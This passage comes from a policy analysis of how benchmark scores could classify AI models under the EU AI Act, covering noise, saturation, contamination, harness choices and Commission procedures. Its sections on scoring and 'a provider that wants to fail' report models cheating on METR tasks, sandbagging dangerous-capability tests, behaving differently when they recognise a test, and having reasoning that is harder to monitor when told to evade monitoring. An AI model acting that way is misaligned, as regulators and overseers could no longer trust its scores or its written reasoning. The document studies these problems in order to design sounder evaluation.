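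The study describes its noise levels as large, which may be true for a long benchmark, but it also recommends using only 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to reduce costs. If a model can solve about half of all the tasks in that benchmark, its score on 50 tasks picked at random by the regulator has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Some of this error cancels out when all models face the same 50 tasks, but a model that happens to be better at the selected tasks would still benefit.

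The choice of benchmarks also matters more than the values of tau suggest. If the authority drops any one of the four benchmarks and keeps the other multipliers, the result changes for at least one model. Dropping MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond or HumanEval moves Mistral Large above GPT-4o, so it passes. Dropping MATH-level-5 leaves Mistral Large failing, and Qwen2.5-72B then fails too. A plain average of the remaining three benchmarks gives the same results for these models. According to the study, HumanEval may be saturated, so replacing it could well be one of the first updates, and that could change Mistral's legal position even if neither its model nor GPT-4o changed.

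A regulator could reduce the problem by placing the line in a gap between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.78 and the next model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scores 1.34. If the line were halfway between them, noise of 2.5 points would move either model across it less than one time in twenty. New models would soon fill the gap, but the line would only need to last until the next six-monthly update. The regulator could also retest any model that scores close to the line.

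Repeating a test doesn't help if the test is faulty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, comes third from last in the study, with a score of −2.66. It repeatedly ran out of its token allowance before giving an answer, so it scored 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Hobbhahn and colleagues report this fault and warn that there may be others. In the three-step procedure, R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended the testing at once, and nobody would have seen the below-chance score on GPQA-diamond.

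Other rows look wrong too. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, has 80.5% on HumanEval and 2.4% on MATH-level-5. These rows also helped determine the weights and the 69% figure. The tests with randomly removed models suggest that a few bad rows hardly affect the ranking of other models, but this doesn't correct the ranking of a model whose own row is wrong.

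The paper describes the calculation as a proof of concept. It acknowledges that it hasn't fully shown what the components mean, and that the result depends on which models and benchmarks are included. It argues that model rankings tend to carry over from one benchmark to another, but the study it cites compares image classifiers, which is weak evidence for a claim about language models. It recommends that any policy using its method allow the authority to replace that method when a better one becomes available.

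### A continuously updated index

Replacing benchmarks every six months makes the JRC method harder to apply, because scores from the old and new sets aren't directly comparable. Someone has to run the new benchmarks on the reference model and on enough other models to recalculate the weights. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the source of the index scores for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, avoids this problem because it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

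Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected result is:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with 150 points on the index should score 59% on the one with the shallow slope and 72% on the one with the steep slope.

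A computer program finds the values that best fit all the known results. If many models have been tested on both an old and a new benchmark, their results show how much harder the new one is, and the old scores remain usable. The original analysis covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks.

When two models both get nearly everything right on the four benchmarks, the JRC formula gives them almost the same score, but this index can still separate them on harder tests. The index also gives a 90% interval for each model, while the JRC formula gives a single figure with no margin of error. A legal rule could take this uncertainty into account, for example by classifying a model only if it is more likely than not to be above the threshold.

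Ho and colleagues also checked whether the combined score is related to performance outside the benchmarks. They compared it with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The combined score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA-diamond alone explained 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. This is evidence that combining many benchmarks measures general ability better than most single benchmarks do, although Ho and colleagues used a different statistical method from the one that Kearns criticises.

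The index has weaknesses for legal purposes. Some of its results come from outside sources that tested different models in different ways, whereas the JRC study would prescribe the conditions. Because the program fits all values together, a new result for one model can slightly change the score of another that was not retested. The choice of data also affects the weights. For example, a benchmark split into two similar halves would count double. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original research and supplied two of its five authors. Epoch AI says that the index is its own independent product, but a regulator would probably want to run the calculation itself, which it could do because the code is public.

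Differences between scores on the scale are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, compares the scale's points to IQ points, because the distance between two scores depends on assumptions in the statistical model. A ten-point gap near the top of the scale doesn't necessarily represent the same difference in ability as a ten-point gap lower down. The order of the models is less sensitive to those assumptions, but a rule that every model within five points of the leader "matches" it would depend on them.

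A single index also doesn't show what a model is good at. In the data behind the index, a second component distinguishes models that are strong in programming but weak in vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 for the cybersecurity version. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its general score barely changed.

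### Thresholds for single dangers

Joaquin Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the benchmark proposal, addresses that gap in a companion study for the same JRC collection, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). He argues that a model can be behind the frontier in general ability and still help someone carry out a cyberattack, and that a general score usually wouldn't reveal this. He would therefore add a second trigger, so that a model could be classified based on its general capabilities, its results on tests for specific harms, or a combination of the two.

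The tests would cover the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models always requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over autonomous models. To limit the cost, every model would first undergo a cheap test of general capability and a quick check for signs of manipulation or loss of control. Models above a minimum level, and models intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo the more demanding tests.

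This design would measure abilities that the formula's four benchmarks do not cover, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer network. But Vanschoren proposes no threshold scores, and he considers the tests for cybersecurity fairly mature but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. One of his examples for manipulation is a game in which one AI model tries to persuade another to give it money. It is hard to say what result in that game should bring a company under the Act's strictest rules.

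Many safety benchmarks also measure propensity rather than capability. Propensity is Vanschoren's term for how often a model produces harmful output when asked. A highly capable model whose safeguards make it refuse would do better on such a test than a weaker model without safeguards. Since safeguards don't take a model out of the class, a domain test for Article 51(1)(a) would have to measure what the model can do when it isn't refusing, for example by testing a version without safeguards.

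Even then, a threshold based on danger would fit the definition imperfectly. Whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons doesn't depend on how good the best model is. If ten models give such help, all ten are above the threshold, even those far behind the leader. Under Article 3(64), the authority would instead have to assess whether a model matches the most advanced models at biology. That test would cover the leading models even if none of them was dangerous, and it could stop covering a model that was still dangerous once better ones appeared.

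## Are evaluations reliable enough for a legal classification?

A provider could dispute the scores behind a classification, whether the Commission set one general threshold or separate ones for skills such as hacking. It could argue that the benchmark was out of date or full of errors, that its model had memorised the answers, or that a different set-up would have given a different result. The Commission would also have reason to doubt the scores, because a provider that wants to stay out of the upper tier benefits from a low score.

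### Saturated and faulty benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought two of their six proposed benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, might be near that point, but considered GPQA-diamond "clearly not saturated". In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new flagship model, gave results for six recent models on GPQA-diamond and many newer tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model carries out tasks through a computer's command line.

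| Model | GPQA-diamond | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 44.5% |

GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so the best and worst of these models are only about seven questions apart. That difference would change a model's total in the JRC formula by 0.11, and ordinary measurement noise can change it by more. On Terminal-Bench, however, Astra scores three times as high as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which comes second on GPQA-diamond. If a legal test required only a GPQA-diamond score within a few points of the leader's, all six models would pass. Saturation therefore tends to put too many models in the upper tier.

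The JRC study's saturation rule wouldn't remove GPQA-diamond, because the three best models score too far below the maximum. Even if the authority lowered the maximum to 96%, Astra's score, to allow for errors in the official answers, GPT-5.6 Sol would still be 1.4 points below it, and the rule allows a gap of only one point. It would make more sense to drop a benchmark when the differences between the leading models are smaller than the measurement error.

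SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, is faulty in a different way because some of its tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), advised developers to stop using it. The company had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had this flaw. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If a correct solution never passes these tests, a model can't score far above 84% through skill alone. A random selection of 50 tasks, the number that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, would contain about eight faulty ones. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but after auditing that benchmark too, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

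Expert-written questions have similar problems. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest section. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), which dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 97.6% on this version. Tier 4 therefore went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months, a little over two of the six-month review periods that the JRC study proposes.

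Faulty questions lower the best models' scores the most. If the official answer to a hard question is wrong, a strong model loses a point for getting it right, while a weak model would have failed anyway. This narrows the gaps between scores at the top of the range, where the legal threshold would be. Correcting the answer key later can then change a model's classification. The authority could keep every model's answers so that it could re-mark them without repeating the tests.

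New benchmarks help with saturation, but those that still separate the leading models tend to be expensive. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's cheapest run of Astra on its test set cost $17,332, far above the limit of roughly $1,000 suggested in the JRC study. The Commission could pay for such tests itself, or several providers could share the infrastructure, as Vanschoren suggests for safety benchmarks.

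### Questions that the model has seen before

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes many benchmarks and discussions of their answers. A model that has seen a question may recall the answer without being able to solve similar problems. This is called contamination, and it can happen unintentionally.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by JRC researchers of about 100 critical publications, gives a clear example from 2023. Two researchers tested GPT-4 on problems from a programming contest website. It regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later.

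The simplest way for an outsider to detect contamination is to compare a model's results on old and new questions, and OpenAI recently did something similar with its own models. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models' exposure to old weaknesses might have affected these results, so it built a version from weaknesses that became known between June and August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new tasks may be harder. But the original results suggested that the two models were much closer in ability than the new results do.

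A provider can also search its training data for the benchmark's text, and an outsider can test whether a model completes a question word for word or does worse when the question is reworded. Providers often don't publish the results of such searches. An October 2024 study of 30 models, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, found that the developers of only nine had reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Even if the authority knows that a model was trained on some of the questions, it still has to estimate what the model would have scored otherwise.

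In a comparison with a reference model, contamination can bias the result in either direction. A model that has memorised test answers may be placed in the upper tier because of memorisation rather than capability. If the reference model has memorised them, the threshold is too high, and other models that belong in the upper tier are left out. These effects cancel out only if both models have benefited equally, which is unlikely when one is a year older than the other.

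The best remedy is to use the hidden questions that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest. The authority could run them through its own interface. Vanschoren notes that AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, already mixes public and private prompts. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen them. If it does much better on equally difficult hidden questions, someone may have trained it to fail the public test.

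If a company keeps its model on its own servers, the authority has to send its hidden test questions there, and the company could save them. To keep the questions hidden, the authority would need to replace them regularly, get an enforceable promise that the company won't store them, or test a copy of the model on computers the authority controls.

### One model, two set-ups

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It determines what input the model receives, which tools it can use and what information it keeps between steps. Evaluators also choose how much the model reasons before it acts. These choices are part of elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do.

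On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize published two headline results for it on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% and 99.9%. For the lower score it used its Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. For the higher one it used a Provider Adapter harness with features that OpenAI had designed, which keep the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort:

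| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra does far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. If the legal threshold were 80%, Astra would meet it in all six runs with the Provider Adapter and in none of the six with the Standard harness.

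OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the difference can be so large. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official harness. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol scored 38.3%.

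OpenAI recommends these settings for comparing models because they match how people use its products. They also give its models much higher scores. ARC Prize still considers the Standard harness, which tests every model under the same minimal conditions, the fair way to compare companies. From now on it will publish both the Standard score and the Provider Adapter score, which measures how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it.

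It is unclear which of these questions matters under Article 51. The definition compares capabilities, which suggests looking at the best a model can do. But the Act distinguishes between models and the systems built on them, so a provider could argue that a memory feature belongs to the system and shouldn't count. That argument is weaker when the provider offers the feature to every customer along with the model, as OpenAI does.

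Mixing the two kinds of result is the worst option, and it is easy to do. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that much of the launch coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. Article 3(64) refers to the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models. If the recorded score were 99.9% and the authority tested a new model with the Standard harness, a model identical to Astra would appear 37 points behind it.

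Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. The trade magazine R&D World gives the results under three rules:

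| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The 270-hour figure is also well outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. If a legal threshold were set at 24 hours, Sol would fall below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two.

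The authority can deal with part of this by fixing the test conditions in advance. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that it publish ready-made tests in Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and prescribe a few standard tools for agent tests: a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. The authority could also set rules in advance for handling cheating, although someone would still have to read the transcripts to find it. Identical conditions make results reproducible but not necessarily fair to every model. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes it may lower their scores more than other models'. The safest approach would be to test both the reference model and the new model under a common harness and under each provider's recommended one, and to investigate if the two comparisons give different results.

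### A provider that wants to fail

Most research on cheating in benchmarks deals with inflated scores, because companies use high scores to attract customers and investors. Eriksson and colleagues describe selective reporting of the best results and recipes for scoring well that circulate online. Under Article 51, however, a high score brings more duties, so a provider may prefer a lower one, at least in its reports to the Commission.

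A provider can understate its model's ability by making the model do worse on the test, which researchers call sandbagging, or by testing a capable model with too little effort. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which leading models, when told to, did worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on harmless ones. The study also found that developers could train models to hide particular abilities or reach a chosen score. It doesn't show that any company has done this to avoid regulation.

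A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, even if its developer doesn't want it to. It could do worse on the test, or it could try harder and do better. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that check may be getting weaker. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the models to evade monitoring, although Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

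Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Providers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal violations.
- The authority prescribes how to run the question-and-answer tests in so much detail that providers have little room to hold back. This is harder for agent tests.
- If the authority gets substantially better results with the methods that the provider says it used, the authority's results count.

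They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers would take a low score to mean a poor model. This works only if customers see the same score as the Commission. OpenAI's announcement of Astra has about 40 rows of results, but they include only one of the JRC study's six benchmarks, GPQA-diamond. A company could score low on the other five without harming its marketing. The legal basket would need to include benchmarks that companies use to sell their models, and the Commission could compare the scores it receives with those in the advertisements.

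The third remedy is probably the strongest, since it gives a provider reason to expect to be caught. But the authority needs enough access to repeat the tests. OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol, a second version it called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report before publication. An evaluation that decides a company's legal duties can't depend on that company's approval.

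These problems make a low score weaker evidence than a high one. Once the authority has excluded contamination and cheating, a high score shows that the model can do the tasks, while a low score shows only that it didn't do them in that set-up. Evaluation is therefore better suited to showing that a model belongs in the upper tier than to showing that it doesn't.

### Do the tests measure the right thing?

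A benchmark with correct answers, secret questions and honest participants can still measure the wrong ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Eriksson and colleagues give an extreme example from medicine. A model seemed very good at recognising collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it had learned to recognise the drains that doctors insert to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, the model's performance fell by more than 20%.

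The problem is usually less dramatic with language models. Professional exams test knowledge and the ability to answer set questions, which language models are good at, but lawyers spend their working day on other things. Most benchmarks also use text, usually in English, and test a model once, alone and under fixed conditions, so they reveal little about how it would work with people or other software. Evaluators also can't write tests for abilities they haven't thought of.

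In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) investigated how common these weaknesses are. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Pairs of reviewers examining the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

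Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics benchmark that takes its questions from an exam students sit without calculators. The exam's writers will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model could do very well on the benchmark and still make mistakes with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely, choosing tasks at random from everything the definition covers, and separately testing incidental skills, such as following a required answer format. Testing those skills separately might have exposed the JRC study's faulty result for DeepSeek-R1, which ran out of tokens before it answered.

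Poor validity is harder to correct in a legal test than noise, because repeating the test produces the same misleading result. A score on exam questions may predict a model's generality and capabilities reasonably well but its systemic risk hardly at all. Under recital 111, assessment tools should predict all three.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that quantitative benchmarks can't yet be the main basis for the assurances policymakers want. In their view, regulators most need a standard way to judge whether a benchmark is trustworthy for a particular purpose. They also warn regulators against relying on citation counts, since a benchmark can become popular for reasons that have little to do with its quality. The study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, which Eriksson co-edited, nevertheless uses citations as one sign of acceptance, though it lets the authority overrule that sign.

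But the review is mostly about using benchmarks to show that a model is safe. Article 51(1)(a) requires only a finding that one model is about as capable as another, which is a much weaker claim. A mathematics test that can't show whether a model will help a terrorist may still be useful evidence of whether it is about as capable as the leading models.

Tests for particular dangers come closer to what the Act is meant to prevent, but they are less mature. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety datasets and notes that many are very narrow and that many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard but not every potential harm, and many models fail more than 10% of its tests. Because fixed tests can miss unexpected behaviour, Vanschoren also wants human experts to attack the models and wants providers to keep monitoring them after release.

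Vanschoren's tiered strategy reserves the expensive tests mostly for models that pass a cheap general screen, so the strategy depends heavily on how reliable that screen is. If a model with dangerous knowledge of biology does badly on the screen, whether by accident or by design, it might never be given the biology test. A fairly low passing score would reduce that risk but lead to more tests on harmless models.

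### How much precision does the law need?

Hobbhahn and colleagues respond to many of these objections on practical grounds. They argue that developers usually run benchmarks anyway and that different benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. They expect that order to hold despite moderate errors in individual scores.

Benchmarks agree most when models differ greatly in ability, and they hardly agree on the six leading models in OpenAI's table. Of the 14 pairs of these models with different scores on GPQA-diamond, Terminal-Bench 4.0 ranks seven in the same order and seven in the opposite order, as would be expected by chance. Much of this is because GPQA-diamond is saturated. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests and is also in OpenAI's table, ranks 12 of the 15 possible pairs in the same order as Terminal-Bench, though the two may share some tasks.

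Unlike a complete ranking, a legal threshold only has to separate models that belong in the upper tier from those that don't. This is easier if the threshold is well below the leading models' scores. Astra would pass a 15% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 in all 12 of ARC Prize's runs, and Sol would meet an eight-hour time-horizon threshold under all three ways of scoring its cheating. Neither model's classification would depend on choices that experts still dispute.

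Lowering the line changes which models are hard to classify. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Sol would score below the 15% line with the official harness and well above it with OpenAI's settings. Some model will always be close to the line, and to classify it the authority would need repeated tests, several harnesses and perhaps its own experts. But it could limit that effort to a few models instead of measuring all of them precisely.

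A low threshold also creates a legal problem. Article 3(64) requires a model to match the most advanced ones, and the further the threshold is below them, the harder it is to show that every model above it does. A threshold at GPT-4o's level, for example, would be easy to apply but would now include small, cheap models. The Commission would have to set the threshold far enough below the leading models to allow for errors in the tests, but not so far that the models it covers no longer fit the definition.

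## What part can evaluation play in classification under the law in force?

Article 51 contains no benchmark threshold of this kind, so test results change a model's status only when someone uses them in a particular procedure. A provider can use them to contest the compute presumption, and the Commission can use them to designate a model that the presumption doesn't cover. The Commission could also add tests to the rules through a delegated act.

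### Contesting the presumption

A notification doesn't have to include test results. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold reports the estimated number of operations to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how it made the estimate. Evaluation matters only if the provider also argues that its model doesn't belong in the upper tier.

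The wording of Article 52(2) suits a capable but harmless model better than one whose training failed. The guidelines address this by relying on the definition of systemic risks, which are specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider that shows its model lacks those capabilities has also shown that it poses no systemic risk. The company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a poor model can therefore argue just that its model is well behind the leading ones.

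Such a provider should submit what it knows about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design and size, its training data and techniques, the tools it is expected to use and how much text it can take in at once. These details make a deliberately low score easier to detect. If a model with a proven design and good data was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations but scores like a much smaller one, the Commission has reason to ask why.

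The provider must produce the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The guidelines don't specify how far behind the leading models a model must be. A gap slightly larger than the measurement error would probably not be enough, since it would show only that the case is close.

Compute counts again when the Commission assesses the arguments, because it considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 operations as well as how it scores. Two models with the same results could therefore get different decisions if one took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train and the other 10^26. Weighing compute again is reasonable when the results are only forecasts, but it is harder to justify for a finished model, whose abilities testers can measure directly, except as a check against sandbagging.

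A company can make an honest forecast that is far too low. Suppose the threshold on some capability scale is 1.8, and a company's small trial models score −1 after 10^23 training operations and 0 after 10^24. Each tenfold increase in compute adds one point, so the company forecasts about 1.3 for a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. But work after the main training run could add 0.7 to 1.3 points, since Heim and Koessler equate it with a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. The finished model would then score between 2.0 and 2.6, above the threshold.

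The guidelines deal with this by making acceptance provisional. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. A model performing far better than forecast would presumably count as a substantial change. The Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as development of the same model, so an upgrade a year after release could lead it to reconsider its decision.

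A provider whose model performs worse than expected is in a weaker position. Article 52(2) lets it present arguments "with its notification", which may be due months before it has any poor test results to show. The provider could still send the results later, but neither Article 52 nor the guidelines provide for a second round of arguments or oblige the Commission to reconsider.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for any of this. The upper-tier duties apply in the meantime, and if the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider. A provider could therefore spend months evaluating and documenting the risks of a model that never had high-impact capabilities.

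### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission has two ways to designate a model. It can use the criteria in Annex XIII, under Article 52(4), or it can act under Article 52(1) when it becomes aware of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified. The choice affects when the duties begin and how the provider can get out of them:

| Route into the upper tier | When the duties begin | Can the provider request reassessment under Article 52(5)? |
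|---|---|---|
| Provider notifies | When the model meets the capability condition | No |
| Commission designates after a missed notification | When the model met the capability condition; a fine is also possible | No |
| Commission designates under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Yes, after six months |

For a strong model trained with little compute, the difference could be many months of duties that the provider didn't know it had. The guidelines describe designation under Article 52(1) as a response to a provider that broke its duty to notify. They limit that duty to models above a compute threshold, so the Commission will presumably use Annex XIII for models below it.

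Annex XIII lists seven criteria: the number of parameters, the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment" of these (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). No criterion has a fixed weight, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee designation and isn't strictly necessary for it. When evidence of capability is limited, market reach may support a designation based on impact. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a separate JRC study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), covers market reach.

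The recital and the article differ on how capable a designated model must be. Article 51(1)(b) requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a), which means matching the most advanced models. The recital compares the model with those "captured by the set threshold", meaning models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The recital's standard is now much lower than the article's, because many older models are above the threshold.

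The difference matters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is just under the compute threshold. The Commission could designate it fairly easily under the recital's wording, because it outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is over the threshold. Under the article's wording, the Commission would have to explain why a model about 12 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index counts as equivalent, or rely on the model's impact instead. The article prevails, but it doesn't define "equivalent", and the Commission could cite the recital to support a broad reading.

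After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. Benchmark results showing that newer models far outperform this one would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether a discovery that the original score was too high because the model had memorised the questions would qualify, since the memorisation happened before the designation even if the discovery came after it. Even with good reasons, the provider can't insist on a full review. According to the text of Article 52 on the European Commission's website, the Commission must take the request into account and "may decide to reassess".

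### Where the evidence would come from

A company with an unclassified model has no duty under the Act to run state-of-the-art evaluations, so the Commission may have little evidence beyond public benchmarks and the company's own claims. The scientific panel can help by sending the Commission a qualified alert, which Article 90 allows when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions in Article 51.

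Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about concrete risks, which fall under point (a) of Article 90(1). An alert that a model matches the most advanced models in capability falls under point (b), so Article 52(4) doesn't mention it. This looks like a drafting error. It should do little harm, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative and can use the contents of any alert when it does.

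Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for the source code. The article gives two purposes for these evaluations. One is to investigate the systemic risks of models already in the upper tier. The other is to check whether a provider is complying with the Act, if the information the Office requested isn't sufficient. Classification as such is not among the purposes the article lists.

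The compliance purpose can still cover an unclassified model. Since the upper-tier duties apply as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities, the AI Office can't tell whether the provider is complying without finding out what the model can do. A qualified alert gives a clearer legal basis, because Article 90 lets the Commission use its investigatory powers, including evaluation, to assess whatever the alert raises. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, and the AI Office began sending formal requests for information that month. These requests normally come before an evaluation under Article 92.

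The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office another possible source of evidence. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and a product based on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the amendments make the Office the sole supervisor of the product, with some exceptions. The Office can order the company to provide access to the product and can appoint outside experts to help. It may use the information only for the purposes of the AI Act, which seem to include classifying the underlying model. Testing the product would show what the model can do with the tools and memory features that customers get, which may be more than it can do in a minimal harness.

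### Should the Commission designate ESM3?

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) propose designating ESM3, a protein-design model. A scientist gives it part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or biological function, and the model fills in the rest. It comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the larger two are available only through the developer's interface, which has safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest because it is the easiest for a malicious user to copy and run.

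The proposal has a problem with its compute figure. Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, ten times the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. They also report that it has 1.4 billion parameters and that its training data comprised 771 billion tokens. For one pass through those data, the usual formula gives:

6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 7.71 × 10^11 ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

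The smallest version would have needed about 165 passes through the data to reach the reported figure, and the largest about 2.4, so the figure probably belongs to the largest. If so, the version that anyone can download is probably below even the 10^23 rule of thumb.

This doesn't settle whether ESM3 is general-purpose, because a model's actual abilities override the rule of thumb. ESM3 clearly meets the definition's requirement that a model can be integrated into other systems, since other software can use its predictions to rank or screen proteins. The dispute is about whether it is general enough.

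Recital 98 supports the case that ESM3 is general enough, because it treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters and learned by filling in hidden parts of proteins. But recital 99's examples of flexible content are text, audio, images and video. The Commission's guidelines go further and single out language, because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

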